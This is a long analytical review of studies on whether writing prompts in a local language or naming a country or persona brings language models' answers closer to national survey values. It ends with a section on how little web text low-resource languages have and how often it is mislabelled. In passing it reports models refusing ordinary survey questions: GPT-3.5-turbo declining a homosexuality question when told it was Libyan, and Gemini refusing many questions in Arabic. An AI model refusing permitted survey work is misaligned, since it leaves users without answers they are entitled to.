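Liu and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about asking in the local language. They put 144 WVS questions to eight models in eight languages, covering ten countries. They had each model estimate what percentage of people would choose each option, rather than pick one answer. They compared these percentages with the survey results, using a score that accounts for the order of the options and equals 1 for a perfect match.

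They tested the local language alone and combined with two other methods. In the first, they told the model to pretend to be a member of the country's population. This is a country cue, although they call it persona steering. In the second, they also gave the model that population's real answers to five questions.

Switching to the local language improved the match in over 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and method. The results for China and Germany give an idea of the size of the improvement:

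| Prompt | China, average of 8 models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, average of 8 models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Local language, no country | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, country role | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, country role | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

On average, the local language worked as well as the country role, and the two together worked better than either alone. But the improvements were modest. Language alone closed about an eighth of the gap for each country. The 82% includes improvements of any size, and when language was the only cue, the improvement was statistically significant for only three of the eight models for China and four for Germany.

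The effect of the local language also differed between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, though OpenAI has since replaced it. Once the prompt named the country, writing it in Chinese raised GPT-5's score for China by only 0.003, and writing it in German made no difference for Germany. The same switch to Chinese raised the score of GPT-4, an older model, by 0.047. Perhaps a stronger model can already use most of what it knows about China when prompted in English, so switching to Chinese adds little. If so, the local language may help weaker models most, provided they can read it. Two countries are too few to establish this, and German did still help GPT-5 when the prompt included real survey answers.

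Combining language and country helped here, but not in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. The scores could explain some of the difference, since a cue can shrink the gap between a model's answers and people's without raising the correlation. The two studies also covered different countries, and estimating percentages is a different task from choosing one answer. These explanations could all be true, and nobody has run both scores on the same answers to find out how much each matters.

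Liu and colleagues' choice of countries limits what their study can show about underrepresented societies. They included only countries where the WVS used a single language, so that they knew which language the respondents had answered in, and only languages that the models supported. This left Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese and Portuguese. The first condition excludes multilingual countries, such as India, Nigeria and Ethiopia, and the second excludes languages that models handle badly.

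### Whose values come with the language?

Asking in the local language could fail to bring out local values even when a model is fluent, if the values it expresses in that language come from elsewhere. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this with prompts that never named a country, comparing models' answers in each language tested with the values of its native speakers and of Americans. They chose Danish and Dutch partly because each is spoken mainly in one country. Danish prompts should produce Danish values if a model's values came from its pretraining text, but more American values if they came from fine-tuning in English.

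In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones. In Danish it was three of the six, and in Portuguese none. The Dutch result is consistent with the high correlation for the Netherlands in the previous study, because Dutch and American values are similar enough that a model can correlate strongly with Dutch answers and even more strongly with American ones.

The result for Portuguese is harder to explain. It may be due to the larger amount of Portuguese text, or to Brazilians and Americans differing more, which makes it easier to tell whose values a model is expressing. The study covers only four languages, too few to separate these explanations.

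Even the best matches in this study were weak, with correlations of around 0.4. The models were also inconsistent. When Rystrøm and colleagues repeatedly resampled the human survey data, the results correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. The models' repeated answers on the same topics agreed less than this, especially outside English. If a model's answers hardly correlate with its own earlier answers, they can't correlate strongly with anybody else's. The models may therefore seem to lack Danish values partly because they have no stable values in Danish.

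Jian and colleagues used the official World Values Survey questionnaires in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, with eight models and 27 countries, including countries where English is a main language. For languages that many countries share, they named the country in both language versions of the prompt, so their test measures what the local language adds to naming the country.

The most striking example is a question that asks people to choose between freedom and security. In the survey, 90% of Jordanians chose security, while 70% of Americans chose freedom. When Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model, was told in English that it was simulating Jordanians, it put 100% of its probability on freedom. When asked the same question in Arabic, it put 79.2% on security.

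This is a large improvement, and it shows that the model could produce something close to the Jordanian answer even though the English prompt didn't elicit it. But Jian and colleagues picked the example to illustrate their point, so it isn't typical. The example also doesn't show whether Arabic made the model better at simulating Jordanians or just more likely to choose security for anyone. Simulating Americans in Arabic would be an easy way to check. If they also chose security, switching to Arabic would have just replaced one default answer with another.

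The overall results were more mixed. Asking in Chinese modestly improved most models' answers, and asking in Arabic or Spanish usually helped too. However, the Llama-3 models became less accurate in Arabic, and Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model in the test, became less accurate in Spanish. Jian and colleagues attribute such failures to differences in how well the models handle each language, which seems plausible for a model as small as Qwen2.5-3B, but less obviously so for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.

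Local-language prompts also didn't necessarily make the models fairer. In four of the eight models, the gains went mainly to particular language groups, which then took over the advantage English-speaking countries had held. Average accuracy can therefore rise while the differences between countries stay the same or grow.

### Languages with little text

Very little of this evidence concerns low-resource languages. The tests by Liu, Rystrøm, Jian and their colleagues included none, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* included only Hindi. Kazemi and colleagues covered eight, but always gave the country name as well.

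Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*. They gave ten models the role of an average person from each of 20 countries, and asked Hofstede's questions about every country in all 20 languages. The languages included Swahili for Tanzania, Urdu for Pakistan and Bengali for Bangladesh.

Sukiennik and colleagues report that matching the language to the country usually helps, but also that models align best on average when prompted in English. Both can be true, because the second finding compares English and Chinese with the average of all the other languages. That average includes many mismatched languages and countries, such as questions about Portugal in Thai, so English could easily beat it even if Swahili were the best language for Tanzania. Their discussion doesn't break the comparison down for the smaller languages, which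 would have been the most useful result for the societies that speak them.

The ranking of countries puts Bangladesh, Portugal, Turkey, Pakistan and Tanzania last, but it scores each country by its distance from the average culture of all 20 countries, divided by the model's error. For the same error, a country with unusual values scores better than one with ordinary values, so the ranking is a poor guide to which countries have the largest remaining gap.

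The clearest results for a low-resource language come from a test of emotions rather than values. *CULEMO* (Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 questions about how people would feel in situations such as not tipping a waiter or having their parents arrange their marriage. At least five people from each of six countries chose between joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and no particular emotion, and the majority answer counted as correct. The models then answered in English or the local language, with or without a sentence naming the country, such as "You live in Ethiopia".

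These are some of the results for Ethiopia, as the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | English, country named | Amharic, country named | English, no country | Amharic, no country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54 | 29 | 48 | 27 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 53 | 43 | 49 | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 49 | 49 | 53 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 51 | 51 | 48 | 52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | 29 | 50 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 14 | 51 | 18 |

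When prompts named the country, nine of the 11 models did better in English than in Amharic, often by a wide margin. The differences were smaller for Hindi, with three models doing equally well in both languages and the rest doing better in English. Belay and colleagues therefore recommend writing in English and naming the country when the local language is low-resource.

This is sensible advice for the weaker models, but the English advantage seems to come largely from their trouble understanding Amharic, and probably not from better knowledge of Ethiopians in English. Llama-3.1-8B did no better in Amharic than random guessing between six options, which gives about 17%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 lost little or nothing by switching to Amharic. When the prompt didn't name the country, both did four points better in Amharic than in English. We would expect this if they used the language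 as a clue to whose feelings to predict, but four points on 400 questions could easily be chance. The English advantage may already have disappeared in today's models, which are much stronger than any of these.

The test has a serious weakness, though it affects Ethiopia less than some other countries. Among the German answers, 87% were "no particular emotion", so a program that always gave this answer would score 87% for Germany, while the best model in the study scored 72%. A model that does better in German than in English may just be naming emotions less often. It's also unclear how far results about emotions apply to values. Knowing that an insult to someone's religion makes Ethiopians angry is related to, but not the same as, knowing how important religion is to them.

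A more encouraging result for a low-resource language comes from Sri Lanka. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) compared models with surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in 12 Asian countries and territories. The surveys were mostly about religion. Pew had published the questions only in English, so the researchers paid experienced translators to put them into the local languages, including Sinhala and Tamil for Sri Lanka and Khmer for Cambodia.

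Gemma-3, an open-weight model from Google, came closer to Sri Lankan opinion when asked in Sinhala instead of English. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence from that opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.32, where 0 is a perfect match. This is the largest improvement that Shankar and colleagues highlight. Two other models improved much less, one with Korean for South Korea and the other with Chinese for Taiwan. Sinhala has by far the least text of the three languages, but the comparison between languages is unreliable because each result comes from a different model.

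A more worrying problem is that the size of the Sinhala improvement depends heavily on the measure used. Shankar and colleagues also calculated the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two sets of percentages are, and it fell only from 0.49 to 0.47, while the first measure improved by almost a third. This is strange because the two usually rise and fall together. Until someone explains the discrepancy or repeats the test, the Sinhala result justifies trying the local language in other low-resource settings, but not assuming that it will work there.

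## Does naming a country or a person work less well for underrepresented societies?

In most tests, naming a country improves a model's answers more for societies far from its default profile, such as Jordan, than for societies close to it, such as Britain. Many of the distant societies are also underrepresented. Their errors start much larger, though, and often remain larger after the country is named. The most direct evidence that such cues move models less for underrepresented cultures comes from a 2026 study, but its figures seem to show the same pattern as the other tests once they are put on a common scale.

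### Jordan, Finland and the cultural map

Tao and colleagues measured the default positions of five OpenAI models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, then told each model that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country. They repeated this for 107 countries and territories. With GPT-4o, the average distance between the model's position and the real population's fell from 2.42 to 1.57. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo improved slightly more, and the older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5-turbo improved less. The remaining distance of 1.57 is about the same as the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay's position.

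Averages hide how much the results differed between countries. Jordan is the researchers' example of a success with GPT-4o, and the other five countries and territories in this table are its worst failures:

| | Distance without a country | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
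| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

Of all the countries, Jordan was furthest from GPT-4o's default and Finland was closest. After the cue, the distance was much smaller for Jordan than for Finland.

The model's answers for Finland had almost no room to improve, but that doesn't explain why they got so much worse. They ended up 2.43 away from the Finns on the map, so naming Finland must have moved them at least 2.23 in the wrong direction. Scarce text is unlikely to be the reason, since Finland and Switzerland are both rich and well documented.

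Naming the country helped for 71% of countries and territories with GPT-4o and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. Libya, an underrepresented society, has no score for GPT-3.5-turbo because the model, when told that it was Libyan, refused to answer a question about homosexuality in all ten wordings.

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five open-weight models. They also checked whether better wording would help. A program called DSPy generated alternative instructions, tried them on the model, and kept those that brought its answers closest to the survey positions on average. The researchers tuned the instructions on 80% of the countries and tested them on the remaining 20%, rotating the groups so that each country served as a test case once. The table gives the average distance, with the best of the four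 tuning set-ups for each model in the last column:

| Model | No country | "You are a citizen of …" | Best optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The last column slightly overstates performance, because it shows the best result, chosen after the fact. Even so, a simple sentence about citizenship produced most of the improvement in four of the five models, and for Llama 3.3 the optimised prompts were no better than that sentence.

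The gains again went mainly to distant countries. With an optimised prompt, the larger GPT-OSS model came 4.289 closer to Jordan and only 0.142 closer to the United States. Many other African, Muslim-majority, South Asian, Latin American and Orthodox European countries also gained a lot. These single-country figures include some used in the tuning, so they are probably somewhat too high. The method also favours distant countries because it minimises the average distance, and the largest distances can be reduced the most.

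Eren and colleagues found that some prompts that improved the average still made the answers worse for particular countries or regions. Rewording the instruction therefore didn't solve the problem seen with Finland and Taiwan in the original test.

### A less tidy picture from Hofstede's questions

The cultural map is a coarse measure, so a second measure is a useful check on the pattern. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model answered 50 times with no country named and 50 times for each of six countries. The score is the total difference between the model and the country across Hofstede's six dimensions.

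Naming the country reduced the total error in seven of the eight models. The exception, Llama 3.1, got worse for five of the six countries. Averaged over the models, the error fell from 159 points to 124 for India and from 128 to 112 for the United States. India's error fell by more than twice as much but remained slightly higher. The error also fell by 19% for Japan and 17% for China, but both stayed among the harder countries to match. For Iran, the error rose by about 4%.

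France did worst, with an error about 14% larger than before. When told to answer for France, all eight models came closer to the American scores than to the French ones. As with Finland, this is hard to explain by a shortage of text.

Larger movements didn't reliably mean better answers either. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 varied their answers between countries more than the other models, yet neither was among the three most accurate models after the cue. Luther and Brown think the two models' answers moved too far.

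*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared prompted models with people in 15 countries on 180 questions and found the models' answers erratic. People from other countries were better stand-ins for a given population than models told to answer like that population. This is a reason not to use prompted models in place of surveys, but it doesn't show whether the cue works worse for underrepresented societies than for others.

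### Describing a person

A persona gives a model more information than a country's name does, but early evidence suggested that this wasn't enough to steer models towards Egyptians' values. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) matched each of 303 Egyptian respondents to the World Values Survey with an American respondent of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Four models, the largest being GPT-3.5, then answered 30 survey questions as each of these people.

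The models scored 47 out of 100 on average for the Egyptians and 59 for the Americans, with partial credit for answers close to the right one. The two groups were matched on age, education and class, so differences in these can't explain the gap.

The gap would probably be smaller across all the questions, because the researchers left out every question on which the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer. This makes sense if the aim is to test whether a model can tell the two countries apart. But it also means that a model that ignores the country and always gives the typical American answer does well for Americans and badly for Egyptians.

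The study also didn't test the model without a persona, so it shows that more error remained for Egyptians, but not whether the persona moved the model less for them.

Within the two countries, the models did worse for people with less education and from lower social classes, who presumably write less of the text online. AlKhamissi and colleagues partly corrected this by prompting the model to reason like an anthropologist about the person's circumstances before answering. In English, this raised GPT-3.5's score for Egyptians from 48 to 51 and made the scores for different classes and levels of education more equal. The gain was small and the model is now very old, but the gain benefited the people the models had represented worst.

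Language models tend to give Western-leaning answers when a persona doesn't name a country. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five open-weight models 234 occupations, such as accountant, nurse and auditor, without naming a country. The answers shifted in understandable ways, with theologians more traditional and auditors and risk analysts more secular, but most occupations stayed in the Western-leaning part of the cultural map. A developer who asks for the views of "a nurse" is therefore likely to get answers closer to those of a Dutch nurse than an Ethiopian one.

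### Four ways of using a country's name

The fullest comparison of cues is the one by Wedgwood and colleagues, which asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions from the World Values Survey. It covered 13 pairs of language and country:

- Egypt, Jordan and Morocco in Arabic;
- Britain, Kenya and the United States in English;
- Argentina, Colombia and Mexico in Spanish;
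- Canada in French, India in Hindi, Russia in Russian and China in Chinese.

The country cues were in the same language as the questions, and the starting point was always the model's answer in English with no country. For most of these countries, the gains therefore combine the effects of the language and of the country's name. This is the average directional alignment (positive means closer to the population's answers):

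| Model | Language only | User's country | Role play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking the model to predict what someone from the country would say worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three country cues worked about equally well. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, prediction beat role play in all 13 pairs. This may be because a prediction separates the population's view from the model's own, whereas a model playing a role may still avoid opinions it has learned not to express.

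Claude shifted more when it made a prediction (0.209) than when the user mentioned a country (0.150), but the extra shift brought it no closer to the survey answers.

The benefits were very uneven between countries. With the prediction cue, the answers of GPT-5.4 and Qwen came closer by these amounts:

| | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Jordan and Morocco (average) | 0.114 | 0.088 |
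| India | 0.093 | 0.042 |
| Russia | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| United States | 0.025 | −0.012 |
| Canada | 0.018 | −0.030 |
| Britain | 0.010 | −0.020 |

Jordan gained the most of the 13 countries in three of the four models. Kenya, Colombia and China were also consistently among the countries that gained most. Kenya is the clearest case, because its questions were in English, so its whole gain came from naming the country.

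This is strong evidence against a general rule that cues move models less for underrepresented societies. However, it covers only a few such societies, and the table lists gains, not final errors, so it can't show which country ended with the largest error.

Qwen's answers for Britain, Canada and the United States moved noticeably too, but about 40% of them got worse and only about a quarter got better. A lack of room for improvement therefore doesn't fully explain the weak results for these countries. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large and obvious contrasts between countries better than small differences between similar ones.

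Gemini gained slightly more than GPT-5.4 for the Arab countries (0.121 against 0.114), but with the prediction cue it gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions overall, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. Its refusals were concentrated in Arabic and, to a lesser extent, Russian and Hindi. A user in Amman might therefore get a better answer or no answer at all, but the score doesn't account for refusals.

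### Religion is easier than trust in the courts

The large gains for countries such as Jordan come mostly from a few subjects. In the same test, GPT-5.4's answers on religion and science moved 0.187 closer with the prediction cue, more than twice its average gain. Qwen's answers on these subjects improved by the same amount, but its answers on trust and civic life moved slightly further away. The answers that improved most included those on the importance of God and the choice between freedom and security. The models did badly on confidence in institutions, the fairness of elections and whether corrupt officials are held to account.

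GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions, missed the unusually high trust that people in China report, and made several low-trust countries look more average than they are. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic.

Someone who had never been to Jordan could guess that religion matters more there than in Britain, but would need much more local knowledge to guess how far Jordanians trust their courts. Naming a country or a person therefore seems to give the model access to a broad and often accurate outline of a society, but not much of the detail.

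Three of the cultural map's ten questions are about God, homosexuality and abortion, which are close to the subjects on which country cues work best. So GPT-4o's close match with Jordan on the map may be weaker evidence of how well it would do on questions about taxes, courts or elections.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found a similar divide in a much larger study. It used ratings of 150 scenarios by over 25,000 people in 90 societies. Each scenario put one of 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in one of ten situations. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then estimated how acceptable people in each society would find it.

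The models were fairly good at telling which societies disapprove of kissing and flirting, but poor at telling which disapprove of ordinary behaviour such as talking. Across all scenarios, the correlation between the estimated and real differences was only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over behaviour they consider vulgar. If so, the amount of text about a society matters less than whether anyone has written down the particular norm.

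### A study that seems to show the opposite

Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *DiSCo* that cues work worst for cultures with little text, and that prompting widens the gap between these cultures and the rest. Their study is the closest to a direct test of this claim, because it compares choices with and without a cue.

Six models answered 304 questions in English about food, family and leisure. Each question had four answers, none of them wrong and each typical of a different culture, with 12 cultures covered in all. The models first chose without any context, then chose again after being told the user's location and that the user wanted something familiar and locally appropriate.

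Without context, British and American answers made up 35% of the models' choices, after adjusting for how often each culture appeared. Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian answers made up 3% each, and answers from Assam, a state in north-eastern India, made up 5%. When given the location and the statement, the models picked the named culture's answer 60% of the time on average. The three lowest rates were 41% for Northern Nigeria, 49% for Ethiopia and 55% for Assam.

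More error clearly remained for the underrepresented cultures, but the evidence that the gap widened is much weaker. Arora and colleagues compare these three cultures with four well-documented ones (Britain, the United States, South Korea and China), and report that the gap grew from about 0.11 to 0.17 on average. But the two numbers seem to be on different scales. The first is a difference in shares of all choices, which average only 8% because 12 cultures divide the total. The second fits a difference in success rates, which average 60%. It can't be a difference in shares, because given the success rates above, the shares would add up to more than 100%.

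To compare like with like, we can convert the default shares into the rate at which models picked a culture's answer when it was available. Each question offered four of the 12 cultures, so this is roughly three times the share:

| | Picked without a cue | Picked with the strongest cue | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four well-documented cultures (average) | about 41% | about 65% | 24 points |
| Assam | about 14% | 55% | 41 points |
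| Ethiopia | about 9% | 49% | 40 points |
| Northern Nigeria | about 9% | 41% | 32 points |

These conversions are rough because some cultures appeared more often than others, but they reverse the conclusion about movement. The cue moved the models further for the underrepresented cultures, and the gap in success rates between the two groups shrank from about 30 points to 17. The cue cut the failure rate by roughly two fifths in both groups.

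The study's measure of what the location adds by itself appears to have the same flaw. On that measure, the location adds 44 to 58 points for Britain, depending on the model, and 25 to 37 for Northern Nigeria. After the same correction, it adds roughly 10 to 20 points for Britain and 20 to 30 for Northern Nigeria.

### How a larger gain can leave a larger gap

The results so far are consistent with each other if a cue usually closes only part of the starting gap. If it closes the same share of the gap for two countries, the one that starts further away gains more but is still left with a larger gap. This can also happen when the cue closes a smaller share for the more distant country, as with the invented countries A and B.

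A real example comes from Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They turned survey questions into dilemmas with two options, such as whether to support a company that wants to replace religious holidays with ones employees choose. Their most detailed persona had a common local name and a written summary of the country's typical survey answers. With this persona, a small Gemma model came closer to both India and Denmark on the cultural map:

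| | India | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Distance without a cue | 3.66 | 2.14 |
| Distance with the persona | 2.55 | 1.19 |
| Gain | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Share of the gap closed | 30% | 44% |

India gained more, but its remaining gap was more than twice Denmark's. Some of that gap may come from comparing choices in dilemmas with answers to survey questions, which are different tasks.

The share of the gap closed is the fairest measure of whether cues work less well for underrepresented societies, and the results are mixed. The share was lower for India than for Denmark here, but higher for India than for the United States in Luther and Brown's test. In the *DiSCo* study, it was about the same for both groups. With GPT-4o on the cultural map, it was over 90% for Jordan, while Finland's gap grew.

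Eriksson and colleagues provide the best evidence that distance matters, though they measure a society's distance from the average of the others rather than from the model's default. All four models estimated the differences between societies to be less than half their real size, so they placed unusual societies too close to the average.

Errors were also larger in less developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between accuracy errors and the Human Development Index. But these societies tended to have more unusual norms, and their ratings varied less across scenarios. Accounting for both characteristics removed most, and in some cases all, of the link with development. Less developed societies may therefore have larger errors mainly because their norms are further from the average, rather than because the models know less about them in particular.

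That result doesn't rule out a disadvantage for underrepresented societies. A model with no specific knowledge of a society would fall back on the average, so its errors would be largest for the most unusual societies. Adjusting for how unusual they are could hide this lack of knowledge. The survey also relied on convenience samples, in which about 70% of participants were students. The researchers found that students' ratings were almost identical to those of the full samples, but these samples may still miss the people least visible online.

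Naming a country can add little to a prompt. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire but gave different ratings. None of the four models reproduced this difference, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

### Instructions in languages other than English

Most of these tests were in English, and models might be better at following instructions in English. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example during a natural disaster, and scored the models' responses from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). They then told the models to be staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority, and measured the difference between the average scores under the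 two instructions.

On average, the instructions had more effect in English than in Romanian or Chinese, the only other languages compared, with a difference of 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, as its answers changed least in English. It scored only 2.4 even when told to defend the government, while Gemma 3 scored almost 5. Samway and colleagues suggest that Claude's safety training, which makes it resist such instructions, may be stronger in English than in other languages.

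This is evidence only about shifts in the models' answers, since the models didn't have to match any population's answers. Taking a political side is also a different task from answering like a Kenyan. The full set of scenarios included Hindi and Zulu, but the test of instructions didn't, so it can't show what happens in languages with little text.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examined, in 31 languages, the direction in Qwen3-32B's internal state that separates its usual assistant behaviour from role play. The direction was close to the English one in high-resource languages (a similarity of 0.85, where 1 is identical) but much less similar in low-resource languages (0.58). Telling a model to play a role could therefore work better or worse in those languages. The study didn't test whether this difference changes the model's answers about values.

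Nobody seems to have compared answers about values with and without a country cue across many low-resource languages. The tests on the cultural map and the *DiSCo* study were in English. Wedgwood and colleagues included only one language below the 0.1% threshold, Hindi. Kazemi and colleagues covered eight but collected no answers without a country cue, and the Amharic test that varied both language and country was about emotions rather than values. It is therefore unknown whether users who say they are from Nigeria benefit less from the cue when they write in Hausa than when they write in English.

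## What local text is there to learn from, and who wrote it?

Speakers of small languages have put little text online, and the people who assemble training data lose some of it and mislabel some of the rest. In most of the smallest languages, over half the remaining pages come from Bible sites or Wikipedia. Larger low-resource languages have more varied text, but the people who write it still differ from the people survey teams interview.

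### How much text there is

The open collections that researchers build from the web are the best guide to how much text developers can use. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes one that covers over 1,000 languages other than English. It was built from 96 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, made between 2013 and April 2024. The table shows the collection's word counts beside the shares of websites that W3Techs measured in August 2026.

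| Language | Share of websites | Words in FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 5.9% | 262 billion |
| Chinese | 1.3% | 544 billion |
| Arabic | 0.6% | 33 billion |
| Lithuanian | 0.2% | 9.1 billion |
| Hindi | under 0.1% | 11.2 billion |
| Icelandic | under 0.1% | 1.7 billion |
| Swahili | under 0.1% | 570 million |
| Amharic | under 0.1% | 240 million |
| Hausa, Shona, Quechua | under 0.1% | not among the 80 largest |

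English, with 49.5% of websites, has a separate dataset called FineWeb.

Website share is only a rough guide to the amount of text. Chinese has less than a quarter of German's share of websites but twice as many words, and Hindi has more words than Lithuanian. Kazemi and colleagues found a link between website share and error, but Hindi and Swahili did better than their website shares predicted. Both have six to nine times as many words as German relative to website share, so the extra text may explain their better results. But if every small language has more text than its website share suggests, this doesn't explain why these two were exceptions.

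Models read text as tokens, which are often shorter than words. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 trillion tokens in the English dataset and 1.5 billion in the Basque part of FineWeb2. The Basque part has 712 million words, so a Basque word takes about two tokens. The other languages counted in the paper take between about 1.3 and 2.4 tokens per word. At these rates, Swahili's 570 million words would make roughly 0.7 to 1.4 billion tokens. English has over ten thousand times as many, and developers typically train a large model on trillions of tokens.

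Amharic's 240 million words would fill about 3,000 books of 80,000 words each. Icelandic has around 1% as many speakers but seven times as much text. Hausa and Shona are not among the 80 languages with the largest datasets, the smallest of which is 2.39 gigabytes, so each must have less than that. For a language written in Latin letters, 2.39 gigabytes is at most about 450 million words.

It is possible to collect more text than these counts show. HPLT 3.0, which Oepen and colleagues built from more web archives, has twice as much Basque. But newer crawls haven't changed the situation much. The August 2026 snapshot from Common Crawl (2026) contains 2.14 billion pages. Amharic accounts for 0.0046% of them, or about 100,000, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* (2026), an automatically generated report based on Common Crawl's statistics.

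### From web page to training text

A crawler is a program that starts from a list of addresses, downloads the pages and follows their links. It easily misses sites that few others link to, and a local forum in a small language is likely to be one of them. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content".

Next, another program estimates which language each page is in, usually from short sequences of letters. If it has no label for a language, it discards pages in that language or files them under a different one. The detector that Common Crawl uses for its own labels covers only 160 languages. Penedo and colleagues chose GlotLID, which has labels for about 1,880.

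The detector also gives a confidence score, and the collectors drop pages that score too low. Penedo and colleagues got the best results for Swahili from a cutoff that removed almost 65% of the pages with that label. Most of these were presumably junk or in other languages, but a cutoff this high probably also removes genuine Swahili, such as posts that mix in English.

They then remove near-copies, keeping one page from each group. This can make a small corpus more varied. In the previous version of HPLT, Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 languages. In version 3.0, which compares pages across all the crawls for most languages, it supplies that share in only seven.

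Finally, filters remove pages that don't look like ordinary prose, for example because they repeat themselves or lack the language's most common words. Penedo and colleagues set the thresholds for several of these filters using each language's Wikipedia, or GlotLID's training texts if the language had no Wikipedia. For most of the smallest languages, those training texts are only the Bible, according to *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026). Collectors may therefore be judging everyday writing, such as chat and gossip, by how much it resembles scripture, though nobody seems to have measured how much of it this removes.

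### Text in the wrong language

Even a very accurate language detector can fill the corpus of a language that has little online text with pages in the wrong language, because so many more pages are in widely used languages. Suppose a crawl has a billion English pages and 50,000 Hausa pages. The detector labels 99% of the Hausa pages correctly and mislabels one English page in 10,000 as Hausa. The "Hausa" corpus then has 49,500 pages of Hausa and 100,000 of English, so about two thirds of it is in the wrong language.

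Penedo and colleagues found this problem on a large scale. In about a third of 1,900 languages, over 10% of the documents contained none of the words that distinguish the language from others. For some small languages with a large relative, the wrong language can make up more than 90% of the text. They removed many of these documents, but their dataset, FineWeb2, still has 506 million words labelled as Middle High German, almost as many as it has for Swahili. People stopped writing Middle High German around 1500, so most of this text is probably something else.

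Earlier tests made language detectors look better than they are. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked native speakers to label lines from real web pages, and used 373,230 of these lines to test eight detectors in 109 languages. GlotLID did best, with an F1 score of 60.4. F1 combines how much of a language a detector finds with how often its label is right, and 100 is perfect. GlotLID scored 94.2 on a standard test of clean, professionally translated sentences. Its true score on web pages may be even lower than 60.4, because the researchers used existing detectors to find the pages, so text that all those detectors miss never entered the test.

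The training texts also create a feedback loop. GlotLID learned many small languages from religious writing, so it tends to pick out religious writing when it sorts the web by language. A corpus can therefore contain a larger share of scripture than the web pages it came from.

Older audits found alarming problems with text in smaller languages. In 2022 Kreutzer and colleagues checked 100 samples by hand from each of 205 corpora and found that the smaller languages had the most unusable and mislabelled text. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of text in Lombard, a language of northern Italy, recounts that only 12% of the English-Lombard sentence pairs in one of these corpora were usable translations. A 2024 check of three Lombard datasets found that 12.8% of the data was correct.

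More recent collections are better, at least for the languages that researchers have checked. Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers read random documents in 23 languages, an average of 348 per language. The 95% intervals for the share of documents in the wrong language were 0–4% for Hindi, 4–11% for Yoruba, 19–31% for Asturian and 66–75% for Bosnian. The language detector confused Asturian with Spanish, and most of the Bosnian corpus was Serbian because the detector had no label for Serbian in Latin letters. Yoruba was the only African language checked, and the choice of languages depended on which readers were available, so the check could easily have missed the worst cases.

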